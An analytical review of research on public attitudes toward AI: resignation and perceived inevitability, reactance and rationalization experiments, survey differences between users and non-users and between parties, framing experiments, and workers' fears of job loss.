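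Resignation shows up more clearly in online discussions of medicine. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 6,514 Reddit posts from 14 medical communities, from January 2020 to March 2026. It found four attitudes to the risks of healthcare AI. Some people were exploring the risks, for example by asking who is liable when AI makes a clinical error. Others were cautious and accepted AI only with safeguards. A third group was skeptical that any safeguards would be enough. The rest were resigned, and wrote more about adapting to the risks than about reducing them.

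The "resigned" posts express rather different opinions. One person called the adoption of AI "inevitable as we progress as a civilization", which could express regret or approval. Another wrote "This is YEARS away from being an issue", which is closer to complacency than to resignation. A third wrote that "Big pharma, big government, big financiers can't allow that to happen". Nayan and colleagues take this as a sign of feeling powerless, and it probably is, but the writer seems to expect powerful institutions to block something rather than impose it. So a person can believe that objecting is useless without believing that AI is unstoppable. The posts come from people already discussing security, privacy or trust in a medical forum, so they cannot show how common resignation is among patients.

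Resignation differs from rationalization because a resigned person does not come to like AI any better. For example, she still thinks an insurer is wrong to let AI reject her claim, but she stops complaining. A poll on whether the practice is acceptable would record her objection, but a legislator who judges opinion by the letters he receives would miss it. Kreps and colleagues found that support for AI slightly exceeds trust in it, which might partly reflect resignation, though they did not test for this.

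The third belief is the easiest to measure directly. FrameWorks Institute, which studies how advocates can communicate about social issues, asked Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI". Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists separate sets of statements about society, the government and corporations. Separating them is useful because someone may think the government could reduce bias but companies never will. The statements cover only bias, though. A full measure of perceived inevitability would also include questions about whether companies would build a system even if most people opposed it, and whether the respondent could avoid it once it was built.

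### Two opposite predictions about unwanted change

Psychologists have long given two accounts of how people react to losing a freedom. Research on rationalization suggests that people look for the good side of the change, while research on reactance suggests that they push back and value the lost freedom more. In a classic reactance experiment, participants rated a record as more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift.

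*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that whether people rationalize a restriction or resist it depends on whether it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. Studies of rationalization had mostly looked at things that had already happened or definitely would, while studies of reactance had looked at restrictions people could get around. For example, the participants who could not have the record as a gift could still buy it.

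In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

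Students who faced a law that was certain to come were more favorable to lower limits than students who had read only about safety, and those who faced a law that was only probable were less favorable. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 4% and 6% of the time, respectively, so the second result just misses the usual 5% threshold. Both effects came from students who drove often and did not appear among infrequent drivers, who had little to lose.

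These students may simply have taken a law's certainty as a sign that it was good, since a law that nobody is fighting may well be a good one. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues had 258 US residents read about the dangers of using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Some also read that a government plan to ban it was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. Everyone then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much they would mind being unable to do it. If people took certainty only as a sign that a law was good, a certain ban in India should have changed their answers as well.

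People who read that a ban on phone use was certain to take effect in their own country valued phone use less than people who read about the same ban in India. When the ban was only likely, those who read about an American ban valued phone use more than those who read about an Indian one. This was true even when there was only a small chance that officials would reject the ban, so a small chance of avoiding a ban seems to be enough to make people resist it.

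Both experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. Some of the second experiment's results are also weaker than they look. Laurin and colleagues report three degrees of freedom for tests comparing two groups. This number depends on how many groups are compared, and for two it is normally one. With one, the same test statistics would mean a 6% probability that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Americans who read that a ban was certain and those who read about no ban. For a very likely ban, the figure would be 10%. The more important comparisons, with India, would still pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

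Laurin and colleagues add two limits. Some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for anyone to rationalize, such as a law that all marriages must be arranged by the state. People's beliefs about a restriction may also matter more than the facts; for example, someone may regard a law that has already passed as still open to repeal.

### Liking what is likely, and liking what has arrived

An older experiment, reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002), found that people like an outcome more when it seems likely, even if it isn't certain. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, the researchers gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different information about each candidate's chances. Partisans found a candidate more desirable when he seemed likelier to win and less desirable when he seemed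 likelier to lose, whether they preferred him or opposed him. The effect appeared only among people who cared about the outcome.

This seems to contradict the phone experiment, in which a very likely ban made people push back. The difference may be that a phone ban takes away something people do every day, whereas an election result takes away nothing that a voter could otherwise have kept. If so, reactance requires both a threatened freedom and some hope of saving it. Neither study tested this explanation.

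Some AI developments resemble the election and others the ban. Most people can only watch the race to build superhuman AI, so they might come to like whatever outcome seems likely. An employee who learns that AI will soon evaluate her work stands to lose a manager who knows her. If Laurin and colleagues are right, she should object more while the plan still needs approval than once it is final. Data centers may be a similar case, because residents can sometimes block them. That might be why opposition to new ones nearby rose in the Annenberg surveys, though higher electricity bills would explain the rise just as well.

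Laurin later tested whether people rationalize a change more once it takes effect, in three field studies published in 2018. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, San Francisco residents surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more positive about it than those surveyed just before. The other two studies found the same kind of shift among Ontario smokers facing a smoking ban in parks and on restaurant patios, and among Americans around Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration.

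The inauguration was as certain the day before as the day after, so certainty cannot be the only trigger for the shift in attitudes. The change actually taking effect seems to matter too. But Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that the San Francisco study surveyed 29 people before the ban and 50 different people after it. In groups that small, a few unusually cheerful respondents could have made much of the difference. Laurin registered her plan in advance for only one of the three studies.

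The size of the shift also seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

Some evidence on AI fits the pattern Laurin would predict. Among voters who told Change Research that AI had already changed their lives, 37% called the change mostly negative and 33% mostly positive. Among those who expected AI to change their lives over the next five years, 43% expected mostly negative changes and 25% mostly positive ones. Voters were thus less negative about the changes AI had already made than about those they expected. They may have rationalized the past changes, or they may expect the coming ones to be bigger and worse.

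Opinion of AI became less favorable in the United States and Switzerland after ChatGPT's release, when rationalization should have made it more favorable. This is a poor test of the theory, because nobody had to use ChatGPT. A better test would survey patients just before and just after their clinic starts using AI to take notes.

### The nearest evidence on AI

The closest experiment on AI told some participants that people around them usually use it, which is not quite the same as telling them that they cannot avoid it. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine starting a job at a consulting firm, where they had to write a market analysis and could get help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In some versions, colleagues or a manager usually asked the AI, and in others they usually asked the analyst. The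 story then said which one the new employee chose and that the client disliked the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average regret (1–5) | Others usually ask the analyst | Others usually ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The employee asked the analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |
| The employee asked the AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |

Choosing AI led to more regret than choosing the analyst, by 1.13 points when the analyst was the usual choice and by 0.65 points when AI was. Seeing others use AI therefore reduced the extra regret by about two-fifths. Whether the example came from colleagues or the manager made no significant difference.

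The top row of the table is more relevant to inevitability. People who say AI is inevitable often warn that those who hold back will fall behind, but in this experiment employees who asked the analyst regretted it hardly any more when everybody else was using AI. One reason may be that they could blame the analyst. When the employee had asked the analyst even though the rest of the office used AI, participants often explained their regret by saying that the analyst was at fault.

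Kornowicz and colleagues measured regret after a failure, not whether participants found using AI acceptable, and participants did not make the choice themselves. Learning that colleagues use AI also suggests that the firm tolerates it and that it works reasonably well, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of believing that AI is inevitable.

An experiment on how to describe AI used an image closer to the idea of inevitability. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) found that members of a nationally representative online sample who read a text about "social progress" supported AI more than those who read one about "Pandora's box". The Pandora's box image suggests that AI can't be undone, but also that it is harmful, so readers may have reacted to the harm rather than the inevitability.

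FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends a message meant to give people a sense of control over AI. The message defines AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data but "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, people who had described AI as a force taking over society began to talk about it as a technology that humans can control. Some who had thought AI could one day take over seemed reassured.

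The focus groups may not show that telling people AI is not conscious makes them less fatalistic about it. Participants may have relaxed because they took "not conscious" to mean "not dangerous", but people cannot always control things that lack consciousness, such as wildfires. The groups had 36 participants, and no comparison group discussed AI without reading a definition. FrameWorks Institute also ran survey experiments with 7,867 adults and a control group between July 2022 and March 2023, but it designed the messages it tested to explain AI and its biases, not to argue that AI is or is not inevitable.

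No published experiment seems to have told randomly assigned groups that AI is inevitable and then measured their attitudes to it. Experiments on AI timelines vary when people expect powerful AI, not whether they think anyone could stop it. Anyone who says that believing AI is inevitable makes people accept it, or turns them against it, is therefore extrapolating from research on speed limits, phone bans and elections.

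The missing experiment would not be hard to run. All participants would read about the same use of AI, such as screening loans at their own bank. One group would be told that the bank will definitely introduce it, another that it probably will but regulators could still refuse, and a third would be told nothing about its chances. If the results with drivers carry over, acceptance should be highest in the first group and lowest in the second. With about 1,600 people per group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would also need to ask whether people would complain or switch banks, because opponents could give up after reading the message even if their opinions stayed the same.

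### Who says that AI is inevitable, and whether it is

Critics argue that AI's inevitability is a story that suits the companies building it. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) objects that this story presents technology as advancing regardless of what people do and want, which makes them feel less able to influence it. The paper collects cases of individuals and groups who have defied the story and sorts them into the four categories named in its title. *How to be 'anti-AI' in the 21st century* (2025) goes further and calls AI "irredeemably harmful, seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation". A reader can accept that people have a choice about AI without accepting that it is irredeemably harmful.

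In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found that technology industry witnesses often treated AI development as unavoidable and that senators took up the idea. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told them that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

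At one hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed a public letter calling for a pause, were among the witnesses at these hearings.

Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow AI, or to shape it in any meaningful way, would not happen. Blumenthal's words support only the claim about slowing AI. He complained that a gold rush has too few law enforcers, so he seems to want more of them. Still, it was odd for a senator to predict that there would be no pause, because senators help decide whether one happens, and the prediction will come true if enough of them make it.

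Leach also sees a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which describes AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that regulation could stall it. Both claims could be true if strict American rules slowed American companies without slowing anyone else, and Dally did warn senators about preserving the US lead. Leach's analysis is better evidence that senators heard the inevitability argument than of how much it influenced them. She picked out themes and representative quotations, which cannot establish what the senators would have done without hearing it.

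The reply to the critics is that competition does make some development hard to stop. If the people saying so profit from it, that is a reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, and a country that does so may lose its lead. Dally added that AI algorithms are already public and that anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button.

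Dally's argument works best for software that already exists, because nobody can recall what thousands of people have copied. It is weaker for the next generation of models, which require enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. Leach cites research showing that nearly every AI startup and laboratory depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A government that wanted to slow development would therefore have only a few companies to regulate at home. It could not regulate developers abroad, so a lasting pause would probably require an agreement between countries, which makes a pause difficult but not impossible.

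The case for inevitability is even weaker for deployment. Even if nobody could stop companies from building an AI system that predicts reoffending, a state could forbid its parole board to use it. Competition puts pressure on some deployment decisions. A bank, for example, may feel it has to adopt AI once its rivals screen loans more cheaply, but a parole board doesn't face that pressure because it has no competitors.

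## How personal use, news and party shape attitudes and reasons

Few people have lost a job to AI or had an algorithm decide their parole, so most people who object to these uses must get their reasons from somewhere else. They may be generalizing from their own use of chatbots, or repeating something they read in the news or heard from a politician they trust. Surveys give some idea of how much each source matters, and experiments show how easily a short text can change the reasons people give.

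### Users see more benefits in AI but about as many harms

Frequent users of AI tend to think better of it than other people do. In mid-2025, Civiqs (2025) found that 44% of Americans called AI a bad thing and 35% called it a good thing, but the most frequent users, a fairly small group, had highly positive opinions of it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center also divided its sample by how often people had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it from once to a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next ten years, followed by the share that expected a negative one. The figures for medical research are from spring 2026, and the others are from that summer.

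| Expected effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 31% / 27% | 52% / 17% | 72% / 10% |
| Education | 14% / 49% | 23% / 42% | 44% / 31% |
| The country overall | 9% / 54% | 14% / 40% | 29% / 29% |
| Jobs | 7% / 58% | 10% / 59% | 16% / 57% |
| Personal privacy | 6% / 68% | 6% / 69% | 7% / 69% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to be good for the country, and far more hopeful about medicine and education. But they expected harm to jobs and privacy about as often as everyone else. They may be slightly less likely to expect harm to jobs once unsure respondents, who were more common among non-users, are excluded. Among people with an opinion, 60% of heavy users expected such harm, compared with 67% of non-users. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular application usually saw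 less risk in it. These results are compatible because someone comfortable with her own chatbot can still expect employers to use AI to cut staff.

Heavy users of AI also want more regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that even the heaviest users and the people most favorable to AI want more regulation. In a Rutgers University survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults who said so.

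Frequent users don't seem to know much more about AI than other people. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when they judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing at random.

Age differences are another reason to doubt that use determines opinion. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to be heavy users (37% versus 21%), but also more likely to expect AI to be bad for the country (47% versus 30%). McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports the same pattern from Pew Research Center, with young adults the most likely to think AI would be negative both for society and for themselves. Their concern is also rising, according to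 Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

### Why use can rise while opinion gets worse

According to Rutgers University, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in August 2026. Other pollsters found that opinion of AI worsened over roughly the same period, which may seem surprising if users like AI more than non-users do.

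It does not have to, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. Suppose 20 people in 100 use AI and 16 of them like it, while 24 of the 80 non-users like it. Then 30 non-users, 12 of whom like AI, start using it. Finally, bad news turns six of the remaining non-users against it.

| | Users who like AI | Non-users who like AI | Everyone who likes AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 |
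| After 30 people start using it | 28 of 50 (56%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 40 of 100 |
| After the bad news | 28 of 50 (56%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 34 of 100 |

Nobody changes their mind between the first and second rows, but the share who like AI falls among both users and non-users, because the new users are less likely to like AI than the early users and more likely to like it than the people who still don't use it. By the end, use has more than doubled and opinion has worsened, but users are still far more favorable than non-users.

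Many of the new users may also be reluctant. In the Rutgers survey, 44% of employed adults used AI for work, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, about 70% of people who use AI at work are required to. Some of them would presumably use it anyway, but there is no reason to expect that requiring people to use AI makes them like it. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". The share of Americans who feel angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% while use spread, but that doesn't show whether the anger came from new users or from people who avoid AI.

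People can also stop using AI. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Annenberg respondents who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Over those four months, the share who were negative about AI's effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. Opinions in the two groups may have moved apart, but the figures would also change this way if users who were already disappointed stopped using AI and nobody changed their mind that summer. The groups are also small enough that the rise among non-users could be due to chance, and some people may have used AI less just because school was out.

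### How much time people think AI saves

To test whether using AI changes what people think of it, researchers have to randomly assign who uses it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total, one of which randomly assigned AI use. All three involved simple tasks that people can finish in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists.

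In one study, some participants predicted how long certain tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Others did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them would use the chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. The 7.5 seconds it saved could be due to chance, and on the easier tasks it made people about 10 seconds slower. They spent an average of 49 seconds writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. AI reduced mental effort by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, less than the 0.90 people had expected.

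Saving time was the most common reason workers gave Shao and colleagues for wanting automation. For tasks as small as these, people who give that reason are mostly wrong that AI will save them time, but they may be right about their own motives. Someone who believes a chatbot will save him a minute may well open it for that reason. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, by contrast, were wrong about what had influenced them.

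These results do not show that workers are wrong about longer tasks. Half a minute of typing can cancel out the benefit when the task is an addition, but it hardly matters when the task would otherwise take an afternoon.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment on the effect of use, participants did two tasks either with AI or by themselves, then chose whether to use AI for each of two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were also more likely to think it was faster. Using AI can therefore improve people's opinion of it, at least for the rest of a session, even when it has not helped them much. Some participants may have taken the first tasks as a hint that the researchers wanted them to use AI. The researchers also did not ask whether people found AI more acceptable, so the experiment explains more about why people keep using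 AI than about why users have a better opinion of it in general.

### What a short text can change

Messages can change the reasons people give more than they change the judgments those reasons are supposed to support. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read a statement by a fictitious politician or no statement. An optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced version combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and wrote two arguments for or against intervention.

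Among people given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. The optimistic statement lowered support for intervention by 2.6 points and raised the share who gave pro-market arguments by 8.3 points. So many people must have adopted a new argument for or against intervention without changing their position on it. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, since the statement was still fresh in people's minds.

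Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which made the arguments especially easy to remember. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of them again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. However, with roughly 750 people per group, the follow-up could easily have missed an effect of less than seven points.

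In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) had 2,142 Americans read a short text on how AI helps the environment, a text on how AI harms it, or no text. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

| | No text | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
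| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The negative text changed people's beliefs about the environment five times as much as their views on regulation. The effect on regulation is also uncertain, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction they predicted. In a two-sided test, the effect would just miss the usual threshold for significance. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

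The positive text, which was largely about saving energy in buildings, raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. This was the largest policy effect in the experiment, and the policy concerned the same technology the text had praised. The negative text also made people expect AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no such effect.

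Longer texts can affect opinion of AI as a whole. In another experiment, in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on its benefits or its dangers. Compared with people who read only the definition, those who read about benefits expected AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas to be 0.40 points better on a seven-point scale, and those who read about dangers expected them to be 0.80 points worse. The article on dangers raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the article on benefits didn't change it detectably.

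The researchers excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they could not apply this rule to the group with no article. If people who skim news about AI differ from people who read it, the groups were no longer quite comparable. The results are also weak evidence about readers who only glance at a headline. When Bingaman and colleagues tested one-sentence messages, 59% supported developing AI after a positive message and 55% after a negative one.

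Telling people that AI will soon match humans has even less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Randomly assigned groups read either no forecast or one saying that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Each forecast made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology, but hardly changed their support for retraining, a universal basic income and other policies, or their estimates of when jobs would disappear.

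Oddly, only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a forecast of imminent change. The result could also be due to chance, since worry did not differ significantly between people who read that AI would arrive soon and those who read that it was decades away.

These experiments suggest that a message works best when it covers something people had not considered and the next question is about the same thing. Most people had probably given little thought to AI's electricity use, so a short text could change their views a lot. They had already heard plenty about AI and jobs by 2024, and a date gave them no new reason to prefer one policy over another. Policy views also depend on things these texts did not mention, such as whether people trust the government to spend money well. Where most people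 already want regulation, there are fewer left for a frightening text to persuade.

In three of the experiments, negative texts had larger effects than positive ones on at least some of the main questions. This may partly explain why opinion worsened as AI got more coverage, but each participant read one message once, while newspaper readers see both kinds for months. The positive environmental text was also about buildings, while the negative one was about AI more generally, so the two differed in more than tone.

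### How the parties traded places

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers University that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence was 46% both times, so the total alone doesn't show these shifts.

This may have happened because people judged AI partly by who was in power. Experience with AI is a less likely cause, since Democrats and Republicans can use the same chatbots. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, between the two surveys, and whether AI serves "the public interest" may sound like a question about the people overseeing it. If so, a Democrat who says in 2026 that she distrusts AI because it is biased may be giving a reason that did not trouble her much two years earlier. Rutgers used an opt-in panel,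 but an unrepresentative panel would not easily make the two parties move in opposite directions.

The parties differ much less on what to do about AI, though the size of the gap depends on the question. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. In an October 2026 Navigator Research survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap grows from 5 points to 13 and then 22 as the question comes closer to judging the current government, though different samples may also explain some of the increase.

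Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious (53% to 29%), according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But opposition to new data centers nearby rose in both parties between spring and summer 2026, by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in Annenberg's surveys.

Competition with China divides voters more clearly. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize being ahead of other countries. People rarely mention China when they explain their views on AI, although most surveys ask about particular tasks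 or dangers, where China is unlikely to come up. People may get this reason mostly from politicians.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether political statements would get people to act. They offered participants an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition on Change.org. Among those who had read no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3.0 points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize, which might explain why parties had said so little about it.

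That conclusion goes too far for the pessimistic statement, which is the one a politician trying to organize opposition would use. Willingness is also a weak measure of action, since only about 3% of participants actually signed. Above all, the fictitious politician belonged to no party, so the experiment tests how people respond to arguments when they don't know which side is making them. The Rutgers figures suggest that people may react differently once they know.

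### Values behind support for AI

People's broader values may help explain which arguments they find convincing. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) measured four such values in 3,524 US adults in spring 2021. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups. Risk-averse people avoid small risks even if it means giving up larger benefits, and techno-skeptics distrust new technology and the companies behind it.

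Techno-skeptics were less supportive of using AI. Surprisingly, individualism, egalitarianism and risk aversion were each associated with more support. Egalitarians are usually warier of new technologies, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that they may expect automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. Some participants in the study by Mun and colleagues did hope that an AI benefits interviewer would be less biased than a human one.

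Agreement bias may also help explain why individualism and egalitarianism, which usually lead people to opposing political views, were both associated with support for using AI. People who tend to agree with survey statements would score high on both values and might also agree that AI should be used.

The values mattered partly because they predicted who expected to benefit from AI. Age, education, politics and similar characteristics alone explained 13% of the differences in how much people expected to benefit personally, and adding the four values raised this to 27%. People who expected benefits were much more likely to support using AI. In the researchers' model, about half of the effect of values and personal characteristics on this support came through expected benefits, and the rest was direct. Expected benefits were much less related to whether people wanted AI regulated, which fits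 the later finding that heavy users expect more good from AI and still want rules for it.

In 2021, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI in general, though more supportive of using it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. By 2026, Republicans were the more confident party. The two parties are unlikely to have swapped basic values in that time, so values can't explain the reversal, but party loyalty probably can. A Democrat was president in both 2021 and late 2024, when Republicans were cooler toward AI.

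### Where the fear of losing a job comes from

Job loss is a good test of where people's reasons for accepting or rejecting AI come from, because researchers can compare what people fear with what has happened. Concern about it is also widely shared. Labow reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should make protecting workers a priority as AI develops.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. In the last wave, they asked all respondents how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among those who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. A minority of more worried workers raised the average. More than half of those who did not use AI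 at work put the chance below 5%, as did 40% of those who did.

The researchers say that 20% is slightly above the two-year rate of job loss from all causes, but the 16% they cite from a government survey is a one-year rate. If workers faced the same risk in each of two years, about 29% would lose a job (1 − 0.84²). The feared 20% is still large, because AI alone would cause about two-thirds as many job losses as all causes do now.

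Hartley and colleagues tested whether AI was already eliminating jobs by checking whether job prospects worsened more after ChatGPT's release in occupations where language models can speed up much of the work than in occupations where they cannot. For each additional ten percentage points of an occupation's workers expected to use AI, based on the nature of the work, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. The share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, from a normal level of about 1.1%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

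Hartley and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that the fears "are not borne out" and that they can rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. Their margin of error allows for an increase in monthly job loss of up to 0.37 percentage points, and at that rate more than 8% of an occupation's workers would lose their jobs over two years. Comparing occupations would also miss any losses that hit all of them equally. Using Anthropic's measure of exposure, the researchers found a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. They trust this result less because the measure is based on where people actually use AI, and firms may adopt AI most where they were already cutting costs.

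The timing matters even more, because the data on postings end in February 2025 and those on unemployment in November 2025, while workers in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. Their predictions may turn out to be too gloomy, but past layoffs can't show that. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether workers are misreading their experience or correctly foreseeing losses that haven't happened yet.

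Workers' fear of losing their jobs may come from experience at work, if mass layoffs have not caused it. Workers who used AI for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job 3.2 percentage points higher, even compared with people of similar age and education in the same broad occupation. Among workers who used AI, the more fearful half were less likely to use it for writing (33.9% versus 48.5%) and more likely to use it for programming (16.9% versus 12.8%) and designing technology (18.9% versus 12.9%).

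Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from watching AI do a central part of their job. A programmer who sees it write good code learns something about her own job prospects, while a manager who uses it to tidy up e-mails mostly saves effort. This is plausible, but people who already expect AI to threaten their jobs may also practice using it to keep up. Or both the use and the fear could come from an employer who pushes staff to use AI and also talks about cutting jobs.

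Other surveys suggest that experience at work is only part of the explanation. In spring 2026, 41% of employed Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Among employed Democrats the figure was 48%, compared with 30% among employed Republicans. The gap is wide enough to suggest that party affects even what people expect for themselves, though Democrats may also work in more exposed occupations. Worry did not clearly rise with AI use, since 42% of heavy users were worried, compared with 46% of the small number of workers who never used AI. The survey also counted use outside work, so this result doesn't contradict Hartley and colleagues.

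Many people who mention jobs may not be thinking of their own. Among adults under 30, 69% expected AI to be bad for employment, the highest share of any age group, but only about a third of those with jobs were worried for themselves, compared with almost half among people aged 30 to 49. Similarly, in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic statement made many more people write about job losses but did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to lose their own job.
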